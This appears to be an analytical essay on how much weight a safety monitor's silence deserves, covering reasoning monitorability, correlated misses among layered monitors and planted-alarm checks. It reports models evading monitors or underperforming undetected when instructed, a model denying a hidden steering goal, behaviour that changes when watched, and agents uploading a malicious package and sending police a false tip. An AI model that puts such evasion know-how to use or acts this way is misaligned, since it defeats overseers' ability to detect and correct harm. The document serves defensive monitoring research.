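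In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) use a language model to grade whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything needed to reach the answer. The frontier models they tested did well, but Emmons and colleagues caution that this describes models in their default state, not models that are trying to evade a monitor.

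### What removes the evidence from the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can lose its value as evidence even if nobody intends it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists the main concerns: training that puts pressure on the reasoning, a model's knowledge that it is monitored, and designs in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, developers have repeatedly applied such pressure by accident, and models can now do more without writing out their reasoning.

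Looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times, can do more of their work before they write anything. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops and scored monitors on several tasks. When the monitor read only actions, going from four loops to eight lowered the score for a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 93% to 32% on legal judgements and from 79% to 62% on knowledge questions. A larger model's score on legal judgements rose from 96% to 99%. When the monitor read the reasoning and the model had instructions to conceal or evade, more loops lowered the scores on logic, science and engineering tasks but made little difference on the other five.

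Among deployed models, GPT-6 Astra shows the clearest change in monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When instructed to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking reasoning, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as saying that the decline in monitorability covers most output lengths. Forkast attributes the less legible reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design similar to looping.

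OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Either better behaviour or weaker detection would explain this, and the flag count alone can't distinguish them. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's violations and 40% of Astra's, half as many flags would mean the same number of violations. OpenAI's other evaluations found better behaviour, which favours the first explanation.

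### A deceptive aim that the monitor cannot see

Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a deceptive aim, and a 50% chance that it can conceal the aim if it has one. Over some period of work, the monitor has a 95% chance of raising an alarm if the aim is visible, and a 1% chance if the model has no such aim or conceals it completely.

| Hypothesis | Before | After silence |
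|---|---|---|
| No deceptive aim | 90% | 94.5% |
| Visible deceptive aim | 5% | 0.3% |
| Concealed deceptive aim | 5% | 5.2% |

Silence nearly eliminates the visible aim, while the concealed one becomes very slightly more likely. The total chance of a deceptive aim falls from 10% to 5.5%. A monitor that caught every visible aim would lower it only to 5.3%. In general, if $s$ is the probability that a deceptive model can conceal its aim completely and $m$ the miss rate when it can't,

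$$\text{negative likelihood ratio} = s + (1-s)\,\frac{m}{1-f}$$

The ratio can't fall below $s$, so concealment works like a gap in coverage, except that it comes from the model's abilities rather than from how the operator installed the monitor.

Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that detection can fail completely when the context changes. When the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer, the model they built steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies having this goal. It behaves normally for other users. Their probe flagged 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers at a 2% false-alarm rate, for a negative likelihood ratio of 0.06. When the model made the same denial to free users, the probe flagged 2%, for a ratio of 1.

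The model may not be concealing anything from free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in that role it "believes" it has no hidden goal, so its denial would not be a lie. Either way, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would learn nothing from the probe's silence about how the model treats enterprise customers.

### Good behaviour because of the monitor

A model with a deceptive aim might also behave well whenever it expects a monitor to be running. The monitor then has nothing to detect, so its silence is correct. Suppose the 10% chance of a deceptive aim is made up of an 8% chance that the model acts on that aim only when it thinks it is unwatched and a 2% chance that it acts on it regardless. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before.

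| Hypothesis | Before | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| No deceptive aim | 90% | 91.7% |
| Acts on its aim only when unwatched | 8% | 8.2% |
| Acts on its aim even when watched | 2% | 0.1% |

The chance that the model is acting on a deceptive aim under the monitor falls from 2% to 0.1%. The chance that it would do so with the monitor off falls only from 10% to 8.3%. An operator who removed the monitor because of its quiet record would be relying on the 0.1% figure when the 8.3% figure applied.

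Unmonitored actions within a monitored session raise the same problem if the model can tell which actions are unmonitored. For instance, a monitor's silence on shell commands would be weak evidence that file edits are safe if the model knows no classifier will check them.

Tests of the monitor can mislead for a similar reason. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model could recognize a test of lie detectors and lie clumsily in it, keeping subtler lies for real use. The measured detection rate would then be too high. OpenAI looks for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, but measures it only where the model writes it down. A low count could therefore mean the model rarely reasons this way or rarely writes such reasoning down.

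### How much weight silence deserves

People who treat a monitor's sustained silence as strong evidence can point to limits on what models can do. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most sophisticated deception known in language models relied on written reasoning, and that models struggled to carry out complicated plans without it. Models were also poor at disguising their reasoning. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning as instructed only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. If a harmful plan needs long reasoning and the model can't disguise it, then a monitor's silence after reading all of the reasoning is good evidence that there is no such plan.

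That argument has weakened quickly. Forkast reports the same kind of score, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra, although the tests may have used different lengths. Even reasoning that a model needs can fail to inform a monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), two small models gave some answers suggested by a hint only when they could write out their reasoning. The monitorability score on those cases was still below its maximum.

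Others give a monitor's silence little weight because nobody has tested a monitor on the models that matter most. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it has no hidden goal. They still think the detectors could be useful alongside other auditing methods. OpenAI similarly cautions in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

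The prior also matters. In *How will we update about scheming?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming against their developers. He considers separately how far later evidence will settle the question. His estimate is for future systems, but a worried reader might use it as a starting prior. The next table uses the same monitor as before.

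| Chance that a deceptive model can conceal its aim | Starting from 10% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 15% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 23% |
| 100% | 10% | 25% |

Someone who starts at 25% and thinks concealment unlikely ends with a lower risk estimate than someone who starts at 10% and thinks it likely. The chance of concealment should depend on the model and the task. A low value is reasonable when the model has little control over its reasoning and the task requires long written plans. A low value is hard to defend for Astra on a short task, because OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on tests undetected when told to. The 95% detection rate also needs to come from deception similar to the deception at issue. No such rate exists for deception that serves an aim nobody instructed or trained the model to have.

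## Combining several silent monitors

An agent's action often has to pass more than one monitor. For example, a company might use a set of fixed rules, a language model that judges each command, and a person who approves the result. If none of them raises an alarm, multiplying their miss rates gives the chance that all of them would miss a harmful action only if their misses are independent. In that case, two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%.

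The odds rule still applies when several monitors are silent:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{all silent} \mid \text{harm})}{P(\text{all silent} \mid \text{no harm})}$$

The numerator is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful actions on which every monitor stays silent. Multiplying the monitors' separate miss rates gives the joint rate only if their misses are independent among harmful actions. With two monitors, this means the second is equally likely to miss a harmful action whether or not the first missed it. Their alarms don't need to be independent over all actions, and good monitors' alarms won't be, because both monitors will flag mostly harmful actions.

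### The joint miss rate and its limits

For each harmful action, give a monitor a 1 if it misses and a 0 if it raises an alarm. The covariance of two monitors' scores is their joint miss rate $m_{12}$ minus the product of their separate miss rates, $m_1 m_2$. The standard deviation of each score is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. The correlation $\phi$ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

$$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

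Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same identity for layers of protection around a language model. Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; m_1+m_2-1) \;\le\; m_{12} \;\le\; \min(m_1, m_2)$$

Two monitors together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. At best, they never miss the same action, but if their miss rates add up to more than 100%, some overlap is unavoidable.

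The table shows two monitors that each miss 10%, with a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 and no false alarms.

| Correlation between misses | Joint miss rate | Risk after both are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1 in 35,700 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1 in 18,200 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor removes less than half of the misses instead of nine tenths.

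A small correlation can also hide a complete overlap. If one monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, the correlation can't exceed 0.20, and at that value the weaker monitor catches nothing that the stronger one missed. A conditional miss rate is easier to interpret:

$$m_{12} = m_1 \times P(\text{second silent} \mid \text{harm, first silent})$$

The last factor is the second monitor's miss rate on harmful actions that the first one missed. An operator deciding whether to add the second monitor needs that rate, not its miss rate on all harmful actions.

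### Why separately built monitors miss the same actions

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To make critical programs more reliable, some proposed having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. Their argument relied on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

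Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran every program on the same million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, one would expect only about 125 such cases.

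The shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one student checked for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why such overlaps should be expected even when the teams never communicate. Let $\theta(x)$ be the difficulty of input $x$, meaning the probability that a program picked at random from all those the teams might write fails on it. Two independently written programs both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, that gives

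$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product that independence predicts. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For monitors, $x$ is a harmful action and $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a monitor of a given type misses it. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are easy to catch and each monitor misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each monitor misses 95% of them. Each monitor then misses 14% of harmful actions on average. Two monitors together miss 9.3%, compared with about 2% if their misses were independent. Adding a third lowers the joint miss rate only to 8.6%. Once one monitor has missed a harmful action, the action is probably a hard one, so the others will probably miss it too.

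Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the extra term becomes a covariance. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies this form to AI models that check code written by other AI models:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

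If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence predicts.

Gaps in coverage can make the covariance between two monitors' misses positive or negative. Suppose each monitor examines 90% of harmful actions and misses 17% of those, for an overall miss rate of 25.3%. If all their misses were independent, both monitors would miss 6.4% of harmful actions. Now suppose their misses are independent only on the actions they both examine. The joint miss rate is then 12.6% if both skip the same tenth of harmful actions, such as file edits, and 5.7% if each examines the tenth that the other skips.

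Overlap reduces the benefit of a second version but doesn't necessarily remove it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in *Modelling software design diversity* that voting among three of the student programs gave results that were on average about ten times as reliable as those of a single program, though some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

### Common causes and the beta factor

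A single fault can also disable several monitors at once, for example if they share a log that stops recording or a feed that cuts off the end of a long tool output. Similarly, one crash could silence both beacons on Air France 447.

Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, $\beta$, the share of one component's failures whose cause also disables the others. For two monitors with the same miss rate $m$, if the remaining misses are independent,

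$$m_{12} \approx \beta m + (1-\beta)^2 m^2$$

With $m$ at 10% and $\beta$ at 0.1, the joint miss rate is 1.8%. Adding a third monitor with the same weakness lowers it to about 1.1%, and adding more monitors can't bring it below 1%.

The beta factor matters more for better monitors. If two monitors each miss 1%, their joint miss rate is 0.01% if they fail independently, but 0.11% with a $\beta$ of 0.1, eleven times as high. Giving the monitors separate logs may then help more than improving either one.

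### Two judges, or a judge and a set of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often several monitors all miss the same harmful agent action. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 harmful enough that a monitor should block them. One monitor was a set of 174 rules that each look for a pattern in the text of an action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models.

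The table starts with one judge, Claude Opus, and adds either a second judge, Claude Haiku, or the rules. The last column uses an assumed prior risk of 1 in 1,000 and leaves out false alarms.

| Silent monitors | Missed, of 560 | Joint miss rate | If independent | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus judge | 59 | 10.5% | – | 1 in 9,500 |
| Opus and Haiku judges | 29 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 1 in 19,300 |
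| Opus judge and rules | 7 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1 in 80,000 |

On its own, the Haiku judge misses fewer harmful actions than the rules do (10.5% against 13.4%). But of the 59 harmful actions that the Opus judge missed, the Haiku judge caught 30 and the rules caught 52. Multiplying the Opus and Haiku judges' miss rates would therefore underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of almost five. In the beta-factor model, that much overlap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.46.

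Using judges from different companies didn't noticeably reduce the overlap in their misses. Yang also tested a DeepSeek model on two of the three collections in the test set, and its misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

To compare sets of monitors, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent monitors that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the geometric mean $g$ of the real monitors' miss rates:

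$$n = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\ln g}$$

The two judges together count as $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3 layers, and the Opus judge and the rules together count as about 2.1. If the monitors' misses overlap completely, the number of layers is 1 when their miss rates are equal and somewhat higher when they are unequal.

The number of layers doesn't measure how good the monitors are. The rules missed 46 of 87 harmful actions in the collection about cloud systems and software infrastructure, which they were not written for. Even if their misses were perfectly independent of a judge's, the rules would also miss about half of the harmful actions the judge missed.

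The rules' misses may also overlap with the judges' more than the table suggests. With only seven joint misses, the 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang found no significant correlation between the rules and any judge, but had too little data to show that they were independent.

### When a monitor asks for review

A judge in this study could also return "review", which passes the decision to a person. GPT-5.5 did so on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. The table above counts requests for review as catches, which gives GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 1.4%. Counting them as misses raises that rate to 9.8%, and raises the number of harmful actions missed by both GPT-5.5 and the Haiku judge from 6 to 31.

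A request for review should count as an alarm when updating on silence, because the action did not pass silently. But the total harm that gets through depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who approved dangerous commands 86% of the time, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, would let through most of the dangerous actions flagged for review.

The contrast between judges and rules doesn't depend on this choice. With review counted as a miss, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four judges together were worth 1.65. The rules paired with any one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. The four judges together missed 19 harmful actions, and adding the rules cut that number to 2.

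### A person after auto mode

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers shows how much a person adds to a classifier, because auto mode and a tester each judged the same dangerous commands. The published totals determine the whole joint table:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

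Auto mode alone missed 11.0% of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have lowered that to 10.4%.

If the misses had been independent, the joint miss rate would have been 9.5%, or 100 commands instead of 110. The correlation is 0.09 out of a possible 0.14 for miss rates this far apart, so the misses are less independent than the low figure suggests. But even if they had been independent, the testers would have stopped only about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so the overlap isn't the main reason that the person adds so little.

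If we again use users' 3% rejection rate as the false-alarm rate, a person's approval alone multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.89. After auto mode has already let the command through, the person's miss rate is 110/116, or 94.8%, so approval multiplies the odds by about 0.98. With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and auto mode's March false-alarm rate of 0.4%, auto mode's silence lowers the risk to about 1 in 9,030, and the person's approval then lowers it to about 1 in 9,240.

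That last step could even raise the estimated risk. If people rejected more than 5.2% of the harmless commands that auto mode passes, their approval would be slight evidence of harm.

People may do better when they have less to check. According to Anthropic, testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers weren't working on their own code, which they might guard more carefully. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, though many rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety.

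### False alarms add up too

If any one monitor can stop an action, the false-alarm rate of the set is at least as high as the highest rate among its monitors. For two monitors with false-alarm rates $f_1$ and $f_2$, the combined rate is $f_1 + f_2 - f_{12}$, where $f_{12}$ is the share of harmless actions that both flag. Auto mode, by contrast, stops an action only if both of its stages flag it, which reduces false alarms but adds misses.

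A fair test of a second monitor therefore keeps the total false-alarm rate fixed. Karne ran this test on the seven misuse monitors described earlier, using the 344 harmful requests that Gemma answered only when they were softened. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, failed to flag 153 of them. Adding WildGuard without changing either threshold reduced this to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate to 1.8%. Lowering gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until it alone had a 1.8% false-alarm rate would have reduced the number to 116.

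When Karne raised both thresholds to keep the total at 1%, none of the 21 possible pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. The best pair passed 163 requests, and all seven monitors together passed 184.

Overlapping misses explain only part of this. At the raised thresholds, the best pair would have passed 149 requests even if its misses had been independent, only four fewer than the 153 it did pass. Most of the benefit disappeared because each monitor had to be made less sensitive to keep the pair's combined false alarms within the limit.

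Averaging the two monitors' scores can avoid some of this loss, because two moderately suspicious scores can together trigger an alarm. Averaging helped WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which together passed 133 requests, but they were the only pair for which it beat the best single monitor. Averaging in a weak monitor's scores often made a strong one worse.

### Attackers and assembled sets

No attacker tried to evade the monitors in Yang's study. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful command that matched none of them, then reword it until the judge passed it too. The rules' near-independence from the judges is therefore weak evidence of how the monitors would perform against such an attack.

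Even without an attacker, monitors' misses can overlap more on harder cases. Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark, and every monitor missed most of them. The overlap between the rules' misses and each judge's misses was about halfway between the level expected if they were independent and the maximum possible.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an adaptive attacker against seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They ran an automated search for prompts that would get harmful answers past each safeguard separately and then past the whole set. One safeguard, a guard model, provided nearly all the protection. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against it alone and 2% against all seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

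Without the guard model, attacks succeeded 57% of the time against the other six safeguards combined and 65% of the time against the best of the six alone. The combined rate was higher than the 47% one would predict from the share of harmful requests that got past all six in separate tests. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

These success rates are for whole attacks, including the model's answer, so they aren't the monitors' miss rates. Much of the overlap between safeguards came from the requests themselves. Controlling for how easily the unprotected model gave a harmful answer removed 71% of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

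The assembled set also refused far more harmless requests than expected. On 100 harmless prompts, the guard model alone led to 26 refusals and all seven safeguards together led to 83, compared with the 60 expected from the separate tests. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the instructions given to the model, so in combination they caused refusals that no safeguard caused alone.

### Measuring a set of monitors

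An operator can estimate the joint miss rate by running every monitor on the same labelled harmful actions, with the inputs and thresholds it will have in use, and recording each verdict separately. The estimate needs a confidence interval, and the number of joint misses will often be very small. In one of Yang's three collections, the rules and the judge together caught all 129 harmful actions, whichever judge was used. By the rule of three, the joint miss rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

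To choose an additional monitor, the operator can count how many of the current set's misses each candidate catches, and how many more harmless actions it flags. A candidate's accuracy on its own can be a poor guide to this. Yang tried adding several candidates to every possible set of three judges and counted the new catches over all four sets, with review counted as a miss:

| Addition | Miss rate alone | New catches |
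|---|---|---|
| The rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The rules with an extra pack for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud pack made the rules more accurate but added nothing to the set, because the judges already caught everything new that it caught.

The best monitors to add are likely to be ones that read different inputs from the existing monitors and work differently. Ghanem lists what two AI checkers can have in common: training data, an underlying model, training methods, tools and prompts, a checking method, and the standard they check against. Switching to another company's model changes only some of these. If the existing monitor is a language model that reads commands, an operator could add a fixed rule on where data may be sent, a comparison of files before and after each action, or a monitor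 that reads tool outputs.

The operator should repeat the measurement whenever a model changes, and log which model gave each verdict. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, and the substitution was usually visible only in the log. When a later run used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of Sonnet 5, that judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, but its false alarms rose from 4 to 76 of 379 harmless actions. The judges' misses still overlapped much more with each other than with the rules' misses.

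Adding a monitor helps when it catches a large share of what the others miss and the extra false alarms are manageable. It can also help by covering actions the others never examine, or by continuing to work when another monitor fails. If an operator has only the monitors' separate miss rates, all measured on the same kind of harmful action, the cautious choice is to use the lowest one for the whole set. For Yang's two judges that would be 10.5%, about twice the 5.2% measured for both missing the same action. Multiplying their miss rates would give about a fifth of that measured rate.

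## What a long run without alarms shows

If a monitor returns 1,000 verdicts in a row on one long agent session without an alarm, those verdicts are evidence about whether that session is harmful. When the verdicts cover 1,000 unrelated actions instead, they are mainly evidence about how often the agent does harm.

### Many looks at one episode

In search theory, if each of $k$ independent looks, such as Koopman's glimpses, misses the target with probability $m$, then the probability that they all miss is $m^k$, which soon falls close to zero as $k$ grows.

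The rule fails for a monitor that might be unable to recognize the harm at all. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitor is blind to this kind of harm, and that otherwise it misses 10% of the time on each look. Then

$$P(\text{silent for } k \text{ looks} \mid \text{harm}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1^k$$

The chance of silence on the first look is 19%. The next table compares this formula with the search rule, which would use $0.19^k$. The prior risk is 1 in 1,000, and there are no false alarms.

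| Silent looks | Chance of silence on a harmful episode | Remaining risk | Chance by the search rule | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1 in 5,300 | 19% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 1 in 9,200 | 3.6% | 1 in 27,700 |
| 3 | 10.1% | 1 in 9,900 | 0.7% | 1 in 146,000 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.000006% | 1 in 16 billion |

In a harmful episode, the chance of silence never falls below 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the monitor is blind. After two silent looks at such an episode, the chance that it is blind has risen to 92%, so a third look will probably find nothing either. Any uncertainty about the miss rate $m$ makes repeated misses more likely than the average miss rate suggests, because the average of $m^k$ over $k$ looks is at least as large as the average of $m$ raised to the power $k$. The Beta distribution fitted earlier to 52 test cases gives almost no weight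 to blindness, so it raises the chance that two looks both miss only from 3.4% to 3.7%.

A real monitor can have blind spots like this. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, describe one for agents that operate a desktop computer. It looks for runs that are failing at their task, whether or not they do harm. At each step it combines six signals, such as the amount of text the agent has produced and phrases like "going in circles", into a score $S_t$. It then updates a running total:

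$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, so mild suspicion over many steps can trigger one. Ordinary steps bring the total back towards zero.

The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks, and the monitor caught 42.3% of those failures with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. If the monitor stays silent to the end of a run, the estimated chance of failure therefore falls from 19.7% to about 13%. The monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that used several applications but none on document or media-player tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and behaved normally. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that called for the wrong formatting. Reading more steps of such a run would not help. The rates for document and media-player tasks are rough, because the nine areas other than multi-application tasks had only 43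 failures between them.

The agent's own writing can also mislead a monitor each time it checks. In a cybersecurity test that an outside partner built for Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later found that a new monitor reading this reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A statement that misleads a monitor at one step will probably mislead it at later steps too.

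Silence partway through an episode is weaker evidence of safety than silence at the end. The simple threshold monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested on wrong maths solutions raised their correct alarms about halfway through on average. If a monitor eventually catches 80% of harmful episodes, and half of those alarms come after the midpoint, its miss rate at the midpoint is 60%. For a finished episode, it is safest to use a miss rate measured on whole episodes rather than one calculated by multiplying per-step rates.

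### No real alarms in many actions

Silence over many different actions can put a limit on the base rate of harm, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose reviewers check every alarm over 3,000 independent actions and find that none was real. By the rule of three, real alarms occur on at most 0.1% of such actions, at 95% confidence. The monitor catches only a share $D$ of harmful actions, so

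$$\text{base rate} \le \frac{3}{nD}$$

With auto mode's March detection rate of 83% for overeager actions, the limit is 0.12%. An operator can use this as a cautious prior for the next action. If the monitor is silent on that action too, the residual risk is at most about

$$\frac{3}{n} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

where $m$ is the miss rate, or $1 - D$. With a miss rate of 17%, this is about 1 in 4,900. With the 81% that Ji and colleagues measured in their stress test, it is about 1 in 235. The miss rate is less than five times as high, but the risk is 21 times as high because the miss rate affects both the prior and the update.

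A long run without real alarms sets no upper limit on the base rate if there is a 10% chance that the monitor can't detect the harm in question. Such a run has at least a 10% chance of occurring whatever the base rate, so it can't rule out even a very high rate at 95% confidence. The operator needs other evidence, such as a random audit of actions the monitor didn't flag. A model that misbehaves only when unwatched would also produce a clean record.

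### Correcting the alarm rate

Often nobody checks every alarm, and the operator knows only the share of actions flagged, $a$. If $\pi$ is the base rate of harm and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$a = \pi D + (1-\pi) f$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{a - f}{D - f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the share of people who test positive. In the first example of 10,000 actions, the monitor raised 123 alarms. With a detection rate of 83% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the estimate is 0.0083/0.826, or 1.0%, which matches the true rate.

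The estimator works there because about two thirds of the alarms are real. With these error rates, false alarms outnumber real ones once fewer than about one action in 200 is harmful. Here is what happens to the estimate from 10,000 actions as harm becomes rarer:

| True base rate | Real alarms expected | False alarms expected | Standard error of the estimate | Average estimate if the false-alarm rate is really 0.5% |
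|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | 40 | 0.13 points | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 40 | 0.08 points | 0.22% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40 | 0.08 points | 0.13% |

In the last row, the standard error is eight times the rate the operator wants to know, and the estimate will be zero or negative about half the time. More actions would shrink the standard error but not the bias in the last column. A bias of that size is realistic, because Anthropic's 0.4% comes from only about 40 alarms and its 95% interval includes 0.5%. If some of those alarms were real, the correction would also subtract some real harm.

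Checking the alarms avoids this problem because the estimate then doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate. If $T$ alarms turn out to be real, the estimated base rate is $T/(nD)$. One real alarm in 10,000 actions gives an estimate of 0.012%, with a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.07%.

### When silence suggests a broken monitor

False alarms at least show that the monitor is running. A working monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% should flag about four of every 1,000 harmless actions. If its false alarms are independent, it has only a 1.8% chance of flagging none of the 1,000.

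Suppose an operator initially estimates a 1% chance that the monitor is off. With no alarms, that estimate rises to 7% after 500 actions, 36% after 1,000 and 97% after 2,000. A long gap is weaker evidence that the monitor is off if false alarms come in bursts.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance that the monitor is off rises only from 1% to 1.1% after 1,000 silent actions. A working monitor with so few false alarms produces almost the same record as one that is off, so the operator has to test the monitor to find out whether it is working.

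### Planted alarms and logging checks

A planted alarm is an action that looks harmful but can't do damage, such as a command that sends a file of made-up passwords to a server the operator controls. The operator runs it in an ordinary session and checks that the alarm reaches the person who should respond.

The next table uses the same example but adds the risk that the monitor is blind to the kind of attack the operator is worried about. The planted action is so obvious that any running monitor, even a blind one, has a 95% chance of flagging it. A monitor that isn't blind misses 10% of the attacks the operator is worried about.

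| | At the start | After 1,000 silent actions | After the planted action triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor is off | 1% | 36% | 0% |
| Running, but blind to the attack | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Running, and not blind | 89% | 58% | 90% |
| Effect of the next silence on the odds of harm | × 0.20 | × 0.48 | × 0.19 |

After a long run without alarms, the monitor's silence about the next action is much weaker evidence that the action is safe. That evidence regains its strength when the monitor passes the test by raising an alarm on the planted action. If the planted action had not triggered an alarm, the chance that the monitor was off would have risen to 92%.

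Passing the test doesn't lower the chance of blindness below its starting value, because a blind monitor would usually pass too. A test that imitated the attack more closely would provide stronger evidence. If a blind monitor would catch half of such imitations and a capable one 90%, one pass would lower the chance of blindness from 10% to about 6%.

A passed test also becomes less reassuring with time. Suppose a monitor breaks once every 100 days on average and stays broken until the next test. It will be broken about 5% of the time if it is tested every ten days, and about 0.5% of the time if it is tested daily. Reliability engineers estimate this share by dividing half the interval between tests by the average time to failure.

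Logs can reveal some faults sooner. For every action, the operator should record whether the monitor returned a verdict, its score, how much text it received, and which model and threshold it used. If there are fewer verdicts than actions, some actions went unchecked. A long series of nearly identical scores may mean that the monitor is receiving empty inputs.

### Unintended actions on real websites

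On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told it not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website described no suspect.

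The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the submission. The police criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

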